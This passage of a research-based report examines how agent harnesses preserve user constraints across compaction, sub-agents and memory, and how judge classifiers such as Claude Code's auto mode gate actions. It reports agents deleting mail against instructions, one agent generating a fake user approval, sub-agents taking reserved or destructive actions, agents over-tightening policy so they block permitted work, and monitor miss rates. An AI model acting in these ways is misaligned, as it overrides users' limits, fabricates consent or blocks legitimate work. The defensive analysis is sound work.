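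Another option is to keep the oldest turns word for word and compact only what follows. In Chen's comparison of compaction methods, only this one produced no violations. Keeping only recent turns led to violations in 38% of episodes, compared with 36% for layered summarising and 26% for ordinary summarising. But every ConstraintRot session opens with its rule, so a method that keeps the opening is almost certain to keep the rule. It would not protect a constraint that the user adds on turn 40. If a user begins with "delete whatever looks old" and later says "stop, ask me first", the harness would keep the outdated permission word for word and might drop the restriction.

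Developers who build on a framework need to check whether its standard component for shortening the conversation history keeps the user's rules. Chen tested AutoGen's buffer, which keeps only recent messages, and the agent broke the rule in all 20 runs. With the summarising component from LangMem, a memory library, the violation rate was 95% for DeepSeek-V4 and 70% for GLM-5.1, even though GLM-5.1's own summaries had kept the rules in the main experiment.

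### Constraint Pinning

Pinning means holding a constraint's text outside the part of the context that compaction may rewrite. Chen's version, Constraint Pinning, works in four steps:

1. The harness copies each constraint into a separate buffer.
2. When the context reaches its limit, the harness compacts the rest of the history and leaves the buffer alone.
3. The harness inserts the pinned text, word for word, into the new context.
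4. It checks that the new context still implies every pinned constraint.

The method needs no training and no change to the model or its tools. The pinned text averaged about 47 tokens, and the harness adds it once per compaction. Even a 10,000-token history, which is small for a working agent, grows by less than 0.5%.

Chen tested pinning on all seven models and nine tasks. Compaction alone had led to violations in 30% of episodes, but with pinning there were none in 189 episodes. A larger run of 270 episodes on five models also produced none, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 1.4% for the violation rate on these tasks. The rate also stayed at 0% when the relevant rule was listed with 15 unrelated ones.

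A defence could reach 0% by making agents refuse everything, so Chen also tested seven permitted versions of the tasks, such as emailing a colleague or buying something under the spending limit. Agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of them and wrongly refused 1%, while agents with the rule in a full, uncompacted history completed 90%. Chen credits the pinned rule with helping agents tell permitted actions from forbidden ones, but the pinned agents also had a much shorter context to read, which could have helped by itself. The gap is about eight tasks out of 84, so it is safer to conclude only that pinning did not make agents noticeably more likely to refuse permitted tasks.

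Placing the rule in the system message worked as well as pinning it. Across three models and five tasks, agents broke the rule in 40% of episodes after ordinary compaction and in none with either method. Unlike the system message, pinning also covers rules from users, stored memory and documents. Chen tested a third defence, labelling outside material as untrusted data, but the violation rate was still 43%. Such labels may help for other purposes, but they cannot restore a rule that the summary has dropped.

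The inbox experiment was less encouraging because agents still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions after the constraint had been restated. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A ConstraintRot episode ends with one request and one tool call, soon after the pinned text is added. The mailbox agent kept working, so it had many chances to break the constraint, and the amount of text between the constraint and its next action kept growing. Chen's result shows that pinning can fix the loss of constraints during compaction, but it is only weak evidence of how an agent behaves a hundred steps later.

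### Repeating a constraint between compactions

If a harness re-inserts a rule only at compaction, the repeats may be far apart. Several current Claude models accept a million tokens, so the rule could be hundreds of thousands of tokens back by the next compaction. A harness can instead repeat the rule at intervals or always put it near the end of the context. A user can also repeat the rule by typing it again.

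There is good evidence that a constraint's position in the context matters. In tests by Shen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 finished far fewer tasks unsafely when the user returned to the task and restated the constraint. Santos-Grueiro found a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, which respected 64% to 97% of rules on average when they came last in the context, compared with 36% to 50% when they came earlier.

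Gamage proposes a way to decide how often to repeat a prohibition. Safe Turn Depth (STD) is the turn at which compliance falls to 50%, estimated by drawing a straight line between two tested turns:

STD = t₁ + [(C₁ − 0.5) / (C₁ − C₂)] × (t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ is the last tested turn with compliance above 50%, t₂ is the first with compliance below 50%, and C₁ and C₂ are the compliance rates at those turns. If a model follows a rule in 90% of trials at turn 10 and 40% at turn 20, the STD is 10 + (0.4 / 0.5) × 10, or turn 18.

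"Safe" is too strong a word, because at that depth the model breaks the rule half the time. Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 would require at least 80% compliance and move the limit in this example to turn 12. Even 80% would be far too low for a rule against deleting files.

For Mistral Large 3, Gamage measured 53% compliance with the ban on bullet points at turn 10 and 37% at turn 13, so the same calculation gives 10 + (0.03 / 0.16) × 3, or 10.6 turns. Each rate comes from only 30 trials, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.0 to 16.7 turns. Gamage recommends repeating the rule at least every 10 turns for Mistral and every 7 for Qwen 3.5, whose STD is 7.1.

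Both the Qwen figure and a third result, for Nvidia's Nemotron, look unreliable. Gamage states that STD comes from the trials in which the agent also had 20 extra tool descriptions in its context. In those trials, Qwen's compliance was already 10% at turn 5, so there was no point at which it crossed 50%. The published 7.1 matches the trials without the extra tools, where compliance was 60% at turn 5 and 37% at turn 10. An agent with many tools could therefore need a reminder well before turn 7. Nemotron's STD is given as "more than 25", which is the label for a model that never drops below 50%. With the extra tools, however, its compliance never rose above 43%. A developer who relied on the label would wrongly treat Nemotron as one of the safest models, though it was among the least compliant.

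Turns are also a crude unit. Gamage found that failures correlated with the number of tokens in the context, and that the number of turns added almost no predictive power once tokens were accounted for. The paper therefore suggests converting STD into a token budget, about 15,000 tokens for Mistral. An agent whose tool results average 3,000 tokens a turn would use that up in five turns.

Nobody has shown that repeating a rule at the Safe Turn Depth works. The three conditions in Gamage's study differed only in their tool descriptions, and none repeated the policy, although the abstract presents re-injection as restoring compliance. The proposal is sensible given the other evidence on position, but the specific intervals are untested and come from a formatting rule.

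### SafeContext

The first version of Santos-Grueiro's paper proposed SafeContext, a software layer that combines pinning with reminders. It sorts incoming text into rules and ordinary data, then reserves part of the token budget for the rules so that a long tool result cannot push them out. When the context approaches the size at which the model's average compliance fell below 50% in earlier tests, SafeContext adds short reminders near the final request. Finally, it checks that each rule still refers to the right person, action and object.

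Santos-Grueiro's results were much weaker than Chen's. Santos-Grueiro tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and counted an answer as a success only if it respected every applicable rule. Compared with a harness that cut off old text, pinning with reminders raised the success rate from 2.7% to 6.1%. Compared with a harness that already wrote careful structured summaries, it did not change the success rate, although the average share of rules respected rose by about 6 percentage points. In a separate comparison, that share rose by 12 points with pinning alone and 14 with pinning and reminders, so the reminders added little.

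The test conditions were extreme, so these numbers are limited evidence about products. The whole context could hold only 260 tokens, roughly two paragraphs, and the models were small and old. Still, the results show that a weak model can break rules that are in its context. In the test with realistic tool results, agents with pinning and reminders committed violations in 64% of cases, compared with 65% for structured summaries alone.

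In a later version of the paper, Santos-Grueiro treats the SafeContext results only as a diagnostic and asks what a harness should do when the pinned rules do not fit in the space reserved for them. In 25 of 48 test cases, a harness using ordinary pinning left out some of the rules and called the model anyway. When the harness first checked that every rule fitted, it stopped in those 25 cases instead of calling the model. This check matters little for an email assistant with four short constraints, but it could matter a great deal for a company that pins a long policy manual.

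Losing a rule does not always cause harm. The later version describes 90 runs with larger models, including 20 in which truncation had removed or damaged the policy. The models proposed no unsafe actions. The tool descriptions still contained hints about what was allowed, which may have been enough to prevent them.

### Rules that a pin cannot hold

Pinning requires a rule that someone can quote, so Chen's method excludes implicit constraints. For example, a user who rewrites three of the agent's replies to make them less formal has clearly expressed a preference without stating it. ConstraintRot also introduces each rule in its own turn, which makes the rule easy to find. A real user may mention a rule in a paragraph about something else, and the harness then has to extract it.

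Pinned text also stays the same while the situation changes. Pinning would preserve the email assistant's $100 limit but would not record how much the assistant had already spent. Once the user approves ten deletions, the harness will keep inserting the original deletion ban unless something updates the pin, so the agent will read an approval in its history and a prohibition below it. It may follow the prohibition and ask again for permission it already has, or follow the approval and learn to treat the pinned text as out of date.

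### Real and claimed changes of policy

Constraints can change, so an agent has to accept some updates, but the model cannot reliably distinguish a real change of policy from text that only claims to be one. It receives the pinned rules, the user's messages, web pages, and emails from strangers as one sequence of tokens. Harnesses mark where each part comes from, but the model still has to infer from the text how much authority a statement carries.

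Chen found that such claims could defeat pinning. In 60 episodes with a false claim in the recent context, the violation rate rose from 0% to 17%. Adding a note that nothing in the conversation could override the pinned rule lowered it to 10%. That difference is about four episodes, so the note may have helped less than it appears. Adding more text is unlikely to solve the problem, because a false update can use the same wording as a real one.

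Chen concludes that a full solution needs a trusted channel outside the context. Unlike the model, the harness can verify where an instruction came from, for example by detecting that a user pressed a button in a logged-in session or changed a setting that the agent has no tool to edit. If only those actions can change the pinned rules, the model no longer has to judge whether an update is real. Santos-Grueiro's later version adopts the same principle. A model may help decide which rules are relevant, but a rule's authority has to come from the system's record of who issued it.

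If the email assistant proposes ten deletions, for example, the harness could display the list with an approve button. When the user presses it, the harness would record permission for those ten messages and update the pinned text to match. Neither the model nor text in an incoming email could grant that permission. In one session of the inbox experiment, the agent generated something resembling the user's approval. With this design, the harness would have had no record of the user pressing the button, so it would not have treated that text as approval.

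An instruction file is a trusted channel only if the agent cannot write to it. A coding agent with permission to edit a project can usually edit the project's CLAUDE.md too, and so can anyone who contributes code. Claude Code partly guards against this by asking the user before it loads instructions that a shared project imports from outside the working folder.

The trusted channel protects the record of what the user has allowed, but the model still reads the false claim and may act on it. To prevent the deletion, something other than the agent's model must check the action against that record before the harness carries it out.

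## Keeping a constraint list and checking it before each action

A constraint list is a separate record of the constraints in force, which the harness updates whenever the user adds, changes or withdraws one. For example, it records which deletions the user has already approved, which a pinned reminder that deletions need approval doesn't do. The harness inserts the current list into the context, as it would pinned text, and the agent checks it before acting.

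### What an entry contains

An entry needs at least five fields. For the first of the email assistant's constraints they might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Delete nothing until I approve" |
| Source | The user, first message of the session |
| Scope | Every message in the work mailbox |
| Condition for release | The user approves the deletion of particular messages |
| Status | In force |

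Each entry should record the constraint in the user's own words, because a paraphrase may allow actions that the original forbade. It should also record the source, which shows who has the authority to change the constraint. The scope and release condition are interpretations, usually a model's, and should be kept separate from the user's wording so that a misreading can be corrected later. An entry that no longer applies should stay on the list, marked "revoked" or "expired". If the harness deleted it, nobody could later tell whether the constraint had been withdrawn or the harness had missed it.

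Some constraints also need a running record, such as the amount spent so far. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes an audit record that includes an identifier for each approval and the number of times the agent has acted on it. The harness keeps this record where the agent cannot edit it. The harness can then use the count to detect that the agent has already used the approval for a $60 order and must ask again before placing a second one.

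*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more compact format, with one rule for each tool. Each rule gives the tool's permitted scope and one of three stages: already permitted by the original request, needing later approval, or never permitted. The email assistant's delete tool would need later approval, and its send tool would be limited to company addresses. This format works when a constraint corresponds to a tool, but it has no natural place for a constraint like "don't commit me to anything in replies".

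### Keeping the list up to date

The harness has to extract constraints from what the user writes and merge duplicates. Two entries are safe to merge only if they allow and forbid the same actions, which is the test Santos-Grueiro proposes for paraphrases. "Ask me before deleting" can be merged with "delete nothing until I approve" because both require approval before deletion. "Don't archive anything either" looks similar but extends the ban to archiving, so merging it with them could lose a constraint.

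Users also revise constraints, often without restating them. If the user says "make it $150", a list that only grows will contain both a $100 limit and a $150 limit, with nothing to show which one applies. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments with agent memory in which, once earlier facts had reversed, stores that only added entries did worse than no memory. Revoking the contradicted entries kept accuracy up.

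A constraint can also expire without a new message from the user. Code can check whether "until Friday" has expired, but "until the backlog is finished" requires a judgment about the task. An agent that wrongly concluded the backlog was finished would drop the constraint too early, so it is safer for the harness to ask the user.

The deletion rule shows how these operations fit together over six events:

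| Event | Change to the entry | What the assistant may delete |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes "Delete nothing until I approve" | The harness creates it | Nothing |
| Compaction produces a summary without the rule | None; the harness inserts the list after the summary | Nothing |
| The user types "continue" | None, because this approves no deletion | Nothing |
| The assistant proposes ten newsletters and the user replies "yes, delete those" | The harness adds an exception for those ten message numbers | Those ten |
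| The assistant gives last year's mail to a sub-agent | None; the harness gives the sub-agent a copy | Nothing in last year's mail; the sub-agent can only propose deletions |
| The user writes "you can delete calendar notifications without asking" | The harness narrows the scope to exclude them | Calendar notifications; anything else still needs approval |

The exception in the fourth event applies to specific messages rather than a category, so it doesn't cover another newsletter that arrives an hour later. It also depends on the harness having stored the assistant's proposal, because if compaction happened between the proposal and the reply, "those" would no longer refer to anything in the context. An approve button would avoid this problem. The last event is harder to record precisely, because someone still has to decide whether a given email is a calendar notification.

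### Extracting constraints from user messages

Extraction is the best-tested of these operations. Wang and colleagues built an extractor that runs after every user message. It uses Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, without further training. The model receives the new message, the assistant's previous message and the current list. It uses the previous message only to interpret phrases like "do that going forward" and the list only to avoid duplicates.

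The model checks whether each possible constraint would still apply if the user changed the subject. If the answer is no or uncertain, the model discards the constraint. Otherwise, it writes a one-sentence version with a short quotation from the message as evidence, and the harness adds both to the list. At compaction, the harness appends the whole list to the compacted context.

The researchers tested this on the same three kinds of history as before. The figures are averages over the compaction methods, and the last column shows compliance when the researchers themselves placed the constraint after the summary.

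| Histories | Retention, summary only | Retention, list | Compliance, summary only | Compliance, with list | Compliance, constraint placed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
| Research tasks | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% | 94.4% |

The extractor took 0.03 seconds for a research history, which contains one user message, and at most 12.93 seconds for the chat histories, which average 257 user messages. At about 0.05 seconds per message, the delay is too small to justify leaving the extractor out.

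The test constraints were probably easier to find than real ones, because in the standard setup each began with "For the rest of this session", which almost answers the question in the extractor's prompt. Even so, the extractor retained only 88.2% of action constraints, the kind that prevent unwanted deletions, and 82.7% of those in chat. This was the lowest retention of any constraint type.

Discarding uncertain cases makes sense for formatting preferences, but not for a ban on deletion. If the ban is missing from the list, the agent might delete the user's mail, whereas an unnecessary entry might only lead to one extra question. The prompt also includes an instruction to ignore anything about the current task, so the model could skip "don't delete anything while you sort this". A developer could set a lower threshold for adding prohibitions and show the user each new entry, which would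 make mistakes easy to correct.

The compliance figures come from the two-option test, in which the model answers soon after reading the list. In the inbox experiment, restating the constraint did not prevent every deletion. An appended list gives the model much the same text, so there is little reason to expect it to do better over a long run.

Reading only user messages also keeps web pages and incoming emails from adding entries to the list. Shah and Kathrotia recommend extracting constraints before any untrusted material enters the context, and checking after each compaction that every constraint on the list still holds in the summary. A stranger's email can still add an entry if the user pastes it into the chat, because the extractor reads it as part of the user's message. The extractor also misses rules that the user refers to without quoting, as in "follow the travel policy I attached".

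### Tracking many constraints at once

*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a list helps when constraints accumulate during a task. The benchmark has 307 household tasks, each with about 41 hidden constraints at the middle difficulty level. A model asked to remove wrinkles from a suit might propose ironing it, and only then be told that the house has no iron or that the user worries about very hot tools. It then has to write a new plan.

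The ten models broke previously disclosed constraints about 0.8 times per task on average. For four of them, the researchers appended every constraint disclosed so far to the input at each turn. The share of tasks that ended with a plan satisfying all the constraints typically rose by 5% to 15%. Accuracy, which also requires a plan that would work, rose by less than 3% for three of the four models.

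Liu and colleagues conclude that tracking solves only part of the problem. That is right for planning as a whole, since the tracker could not give the models better ideas for removing wrinkles without an iron. But a constraint list is meant to improve compliance, and the tracker did improve it.

### Handing constraints to sub-agents

An agent can delegate part of a task to a sub-agent, which has its own context. The first agent usually hands over the work by writing a prompt. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a framework for personal agents, points out that a correct hand-over therefore depends on how the delegating model words the prompt. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an ordinary sub-agent starts with a fresh context, while a "fork" inherits everything. The handbook recommends that every brief state which tools and actions the sub-agent may use and when it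 should stop and report uncertainty.

Permissions can pass to a sub-agent more easily than constraints. The orchestration rules in *MS-Eval* (2026), a delegation benchmark, give sub-agents the parent's tools and workspace permissions by default but require each prompt to be self-contained. Under such rules, the email assistant's sub-agent would get the delete tool automatically but would learn of the deletion ban only if the assistant wrote it into the prompt.

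Xu and colleagues recount a July 2026 case in which a user asked a Codex agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project folder, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. They say that OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had never authorised. The case may not have involved a lost instruction.

The MasDrift benchmark directly tests whether agents lose instructions. It has 600 office tasks in which the user reserves some actions for later approval, such as preparing a batch of payments without issuing any. The agents have the tools to take both the permitted and the reserved actions. Across five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, compared with 0.7% for networks of equal agents and 11.7% for hierarchies, where supervisors passed work down to other agents. The rate rose from 2.7% with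 one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three, but the deeper hierarchies also made more hand-overs and exposed more tools, so depth may not be the only cause. Hierarchies also completed more tasks (97.1%, compared with about 86% for the other two arrangements), which gives developers a reason to accept the risk.

More than 70% of lost constraints were already missing or weakened after the first hand-over, regardless of the hierarchy's depth. How often agents then took a reserved action depended on which model received the work. When GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role, the constraint failed to reach the acting agent intact in 44.7% of runs, but in hierarchies the agents took a reserved action in only 1.0% of tasks. When Sol directed the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, they took a reserved action in 24.9% of tasks. Chen similarly found that one model's omissions in summaries led another to break rules.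 Many developers will use a strong model to direct cheap ones because it saves money.

Xu and colleagues compared two ways of preserving the constraints. In the first, each agent passed a written policy to the next and could make it stricter but never looser. This eliminated reserved actions, but the agents tightened the policy so far beyond what the user had asked that it blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the tasks required and lowered completion by up to 36.3 percentage points. In the second, the harness kept one policy drawn from the original request and compared every call with it. Unauthorised actions fell in all six model configurations, and completion dropped by only 1.6 points overall. Some violations remained, partly because the test automatically approved every request for confirmation.

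A sub-agent should receive a copy of the constraint list because it may need one to plan sensibly, but the harness should keep the original and treat it as authoritative. The harness should accept an approval reported by the sub-agent only if it can trace that approval to the user.

### Carrying limits into later sessions

Many agents carry information between sessions in a memory made up of short notes that a model writes from past conversations. A note can keep a fact but omit the limits on its use. For example, if the user approves ten newsletter deletions on Monday and the model writes "the user wants newsletters deleted", on Tuesday the agent reads the note as a standing permission that the user never gave.

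Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this "authority collapse". They built 350 pairs of conversation histories. In each pair, the same statement comes directly from the user in one history and, in the other, from a source that cannot speak for the user, such as a third-party report or the assistant's own suggestion. They then turned the histories into notes using seven methods of writing memories, each run with seven models.

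In 48 of the 49 combinations, some notes gave a statement more authority than its source justified. The other combination stored none of the unauthorised statements. On average, the notes left out 74.0% of these statements, kept 8.2% with their limits and kept 17.8% without them. So about two-thirds of the statements kept in the notes lost their limits.

The researchers then gave seven models a ready-made note and a task in which acting on it was forbidden.

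| What the model received | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|
| The statement alone | 50.3% |
| The statement with its source described in words | 40.5% |
| The statement alone, with an authority label | 5.8% |
| The statement with its source and a label | 2.7% |

The label was "authorized" for something the user had said, "attested" for something from the assistant and "unendorsed" for something from a tool. Labelling did not reduce success on the tasks where acting on the note was allowed. But it works only if the model heeds the label, and it was much less reliable with GPT-5.4 mini, which still acted without authority in 33.1% of cases when given both the statement and a label.

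In a full test, one model wrote the memories and acted on them, while another identified the message each memory came from. Fixed rules then labelled each memory according to who had sent that message. With the labels, unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) to none, while success on permitted tasks was 39.7% without labels and 40.0% with them. The stored memories omitted the necessary fact in 94 of the 350 permitted cases, and the model often failed even when the fact had been stored.

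The same approach suits a constraint list, where the source field already serves as a label. An entry moved into long-term memory should keep its source, scope and release condition. As a precaution, a harness might also let approvals expire at the end of a session but carry prohibitions over, since forgetting an approval only means the agent has to ask again.

### Checking an action against the list

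A list in the context does nothing unless the agent uses it. The check before each action has four steps:

1. Select the constraints that apply to the proposed tool call, given the tool, its target and the scope of each entry.
2. Find any facts needed to apply them, such as whether the user has approved message 212 or how much money is left.
3. Compare the action with each constraint.
4. Proceed if it satisfies all of them. Otherwise revise the action or ask the user.

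Suppose the email assistant drafts a reply promising a colleague the figures by Tuesday. The draft complies with the ban on outside email but breaks the rule against commitments. The assistant could instead write that the user will confirm a date, and then send the reply.

A revised plan needs to be checked against the whole list again. In another AdaPlanBench test, the researchers told models which parts of a failed plan were weak and let them try again. Accuracy improved by around 10%, but the share of plans satisfying every constraint fell by roughly 40% for two open-weight models and 20% for two proprietary ones. Fixing one fault often broke a constraint that the earlier plan had satisfied.

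Agents are also unreliable at asking, and telling them to ask when in doubt helps little if they don't notice the ambiguity. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on office tasks, 45 of which were ambiguous. In one, the user wants "Alice's Q3 Plan email" forwarded, and Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The system prompt told the models to ask a short question instead of guessing, but they acted without asking in 38.8% of runs on the ambiguous tasks, ranging from 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. The rate was 10.6% when the item stood alone and 76.1% when it belonged to something like an email thread or a recurring series of meetings.

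### Checking before reading

The agent has to check the list before it does anything a constraint could forbid. All four of the email assistant's constraints limit actions, so it can safely read the mailbox before deciding what to do. Other constraints, such as "don't open anything in the confidential folder", apply to reading itself.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests agents on 100 pairs of workplace tasks. Both tasks in a pair begin with the same request, but the company's records authorise it in only one. An agent asked to pay an invoice to a new recipient, for example, should find the payment policy, check that someone has verified the recipient, and only then open the confidential bank details. Some agents looked up the policy and opened the bank details at the same time. They then found that the recipient was unverified and correctly refused to pay, but they had already read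 the confidential details.

The most common failure was reading protected records before seeing the condition that governed them. This accounted for 78.3% of the 1,115 violations that the 11 model configurations committed in the unauthorised tasks, and about four in five of these reads came at the agent's first step. Another 12.4% of violations were changes or disclosures made without enough evidence. Only 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that had already found the relevant facts. The proportions depend on the mix of tasks, since 42 of the 100 pairs restrict reading, but a check on the final action would have caught few of these violations.

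The best configuration, GPT-6.2 Astra, handled both tasks correctly in 59.8% of pairs. It rarely read protected records too early, but it was too cautious with authorised requests, refusing or deferring 31.8% of them. Gemini 4 Neon, at 59.3%, made no unauthorised changes or disclosures, but it read protected records too early in 34.3% of the unauthorised tasks.

### Does a checklist help?

Zhao and Lin also tested a checklist directly. They wrote 12 new pairs of tasks that restrict reading, and finalized them before running any model. In one version of the test, they added a checklist of about sixty words to the request. It named the relevant policy and the conditions to confirm, but gave no hint of whether those conditions held. The figures are the shares of pairs in which the model handled both tasks correctly.

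| Model | Request alone | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 86.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 58.3% | 100% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 30.6% | 97.2% |

The models could evidently apply the rules when prompted to look for them. Across these 12 tasks and 12 others that did not restrict reading, ByteDance's Doubao model issued protected reads alongside the policy lookup in 38.9% of runs without the checklist and 5.6% with it. Every model did this less often with the checklist, but only Doubao's improvement remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

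Each task also had its own checklist, written by someone who already knew the relevant conditions. Zhao and Lin did not test a general reminder to check authorisation first. A user's constraint list is closer to the checklists they tested, because it states the actual limits, but with a long list the agent would also have to work out which entries apply. Their tasks were short, and the conditions did not change while the agent worked.

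There is little evidence on how well agents check their own actions. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) included one such test in *PolicyGuard*, a study of customer-service agents. Before each change to a booking, GPT-5.4 reviewed its proposed action using the company's policy and a checklist for the tool it was about to use. They report that a separate verifier agent, also running on GPT-5.4, was more reliable than this self-check.

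## Using a second model to judge each action

An agent checking its own actions can repeat the mistake that led to them. With a judge model, a second model does the check instead. The harness waits for the judge to decide whether to allow a proposed action before carrying out the tool call.

The judge receives the proposed call, the rules to apply and usually part of the conversation, since whether an action is right can depend on the request. It outputs "allow" or "block", and some systems add "ask the user". If the judge blocks the call, the harness returns the verdict to the agent in place of the tool's result, and the agent can try something else. For example, an email assistant blocked from writing to an outside supplier could save a draft instead.

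### Why not ask the user every time

Coding agents used to ask the user before almost every command. People who see hundreds of these prompts stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object when they are reading.

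Many users also turn off permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's judge blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through them fastest.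 The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so developers working on a live database may do better.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026 and began making the default in August, replaces most prompts with a judge that Anthropic calls the classifier. Anthropic documents a fixed order for each tool call, in which the first matching step usually settles the matter:

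1. The harness applies the user's own allow, ask and deny rules. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code.
2. The harness approves read-only actions and most file edits inside the working directory.
3. The classifier judges nearly everything else, including shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent receives a short reason and continues working.

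The second step saves time, but it also means the classifier won't stop the agent from editing a project file after a user declares a code freeze in the chat. The harness approves such edits without running the classifier.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the CLAUDE.md instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. It does not read the agent's own prose or, with few exceptions, the results of its tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains that the agent's prose could sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and that tool results may contain instructions planted by an attacker. Including both made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When the user's messages were also removed, the classifier caught the most violations but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

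The classifier works in two stages. The first produces a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reads the same material again and reasons before deciding. Most actions clear the first stage, so the slower check rarely runs.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the harness resumes prompting the user. In an unattended run, there is no user to prompt. In March, the harness ended such a run at the limit, but it now blocks the action and lets the agent continue.

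Sub-agents need an extra check because the delegating agent's prompt replaces the user's message, which makes every task in it look authorised. The classifier reviews the task before the sub-agent starts, each action it takes, and its report at the end. The last review can only add a warning, since the work is already done.

### Why "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push

Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* sets out four tiers that determine which rule wins inside the classifier.

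| Tier | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| hard_deny | Blocks whatever the user says | Sending the project's code to an outside review service |
| soft_deny | Blocks unless one of the next two tiers applies | A force-push |
| allow | Makes an exception to a soft block | Deploying to a test environment that resets nightly |
| Explicit user intent | Lifts a remaining soft block | "Force-push this branch" |

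A force-push overwrites the history of a shared branch and can erase other people's work. The instruction "clean up the repo" gives the agent a goal it could reach in many ways, such as deleting temporary files. Force-pushing would be the agent's choice, so the soft block stays in place. The user has to describe the exact action to lift it. Even "you can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't name the branch, and an approval normally covers only one action.

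The email assistant's constraints would fit this scheme fairly well. The ban on outside email could be a hard_deny rule. "Delete nothing until I approve" belongs in soft_deny, where "delete those ten newsletters" would lift it for those ten. But all these entries are prose that a model interprets, so although no permission can override a hard_deny rule, the classifier may still fail to recognise a violation.

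### Boundaries that disappear from the chat

Users can set a limit in the chat without editing settings. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that the default rules would allow. According to Anthropic, the limit holds until the user lifts it in a later message, even if the agent judges that a condition for lifting it has been met. An agent also couldn't lift it by writing the user's approval itself, as happened once in the inbox experiment, because the classifier doesn't read the agent's prose.

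However, the classifier finds these boundaries by rereading the transcript at each check, as the harness does not store them as rules. Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the message that stated a boundary, in which case both the agent and the classifier lose it. Default rules against destructive actions may still catch a mass deletion, but they do not include a user's own $100 limit. Writing the limit in the project's main CLAUDE.md keeps it available to both models, because that file survives compaction.

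### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published the classifier's error rates in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A false alarm is a harmless action that the classifier blocks, and a miss is a dangerous action that it allows.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
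| 52 real actions that went too far | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but causes more misses. The 17% figure is the most relevant to user constraints because those actions came from agents that were trying to help and went beyond what the user wanted. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

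In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to force-push, or treated approval of an earlier action as covering a similar one.

Anthropic has since changed the classifier's rules and made Claude Sonnet 5 its default model. In August, Anthropic reported that hardening had cut the classifier's miss rate from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Those attacks were deliberately malicious, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17%.

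### Vague requests and stated limits

Independent tests give much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced 128 operations tasks whose requests leave the target or scope unclear. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three products on these tasks. The judges approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex.

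In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments. The agent proposes deleting another person's files, and the judge approves. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results, so a judge could have caught them only by guessing.

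Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its scope and resubmitted the same actions.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures with the scope stated are the better guide to standing constraints, because users state those constraints explicitly. But these figures come from only 24 actions in Claude Code, 84 in Codex and 35 in Qwen Code, and the sentences added to state the scope were complete and correct by design. Stating the scope also helped the agents, none of which proposed an out-of-scope action when they repeated all the tasks with the extra sentence.

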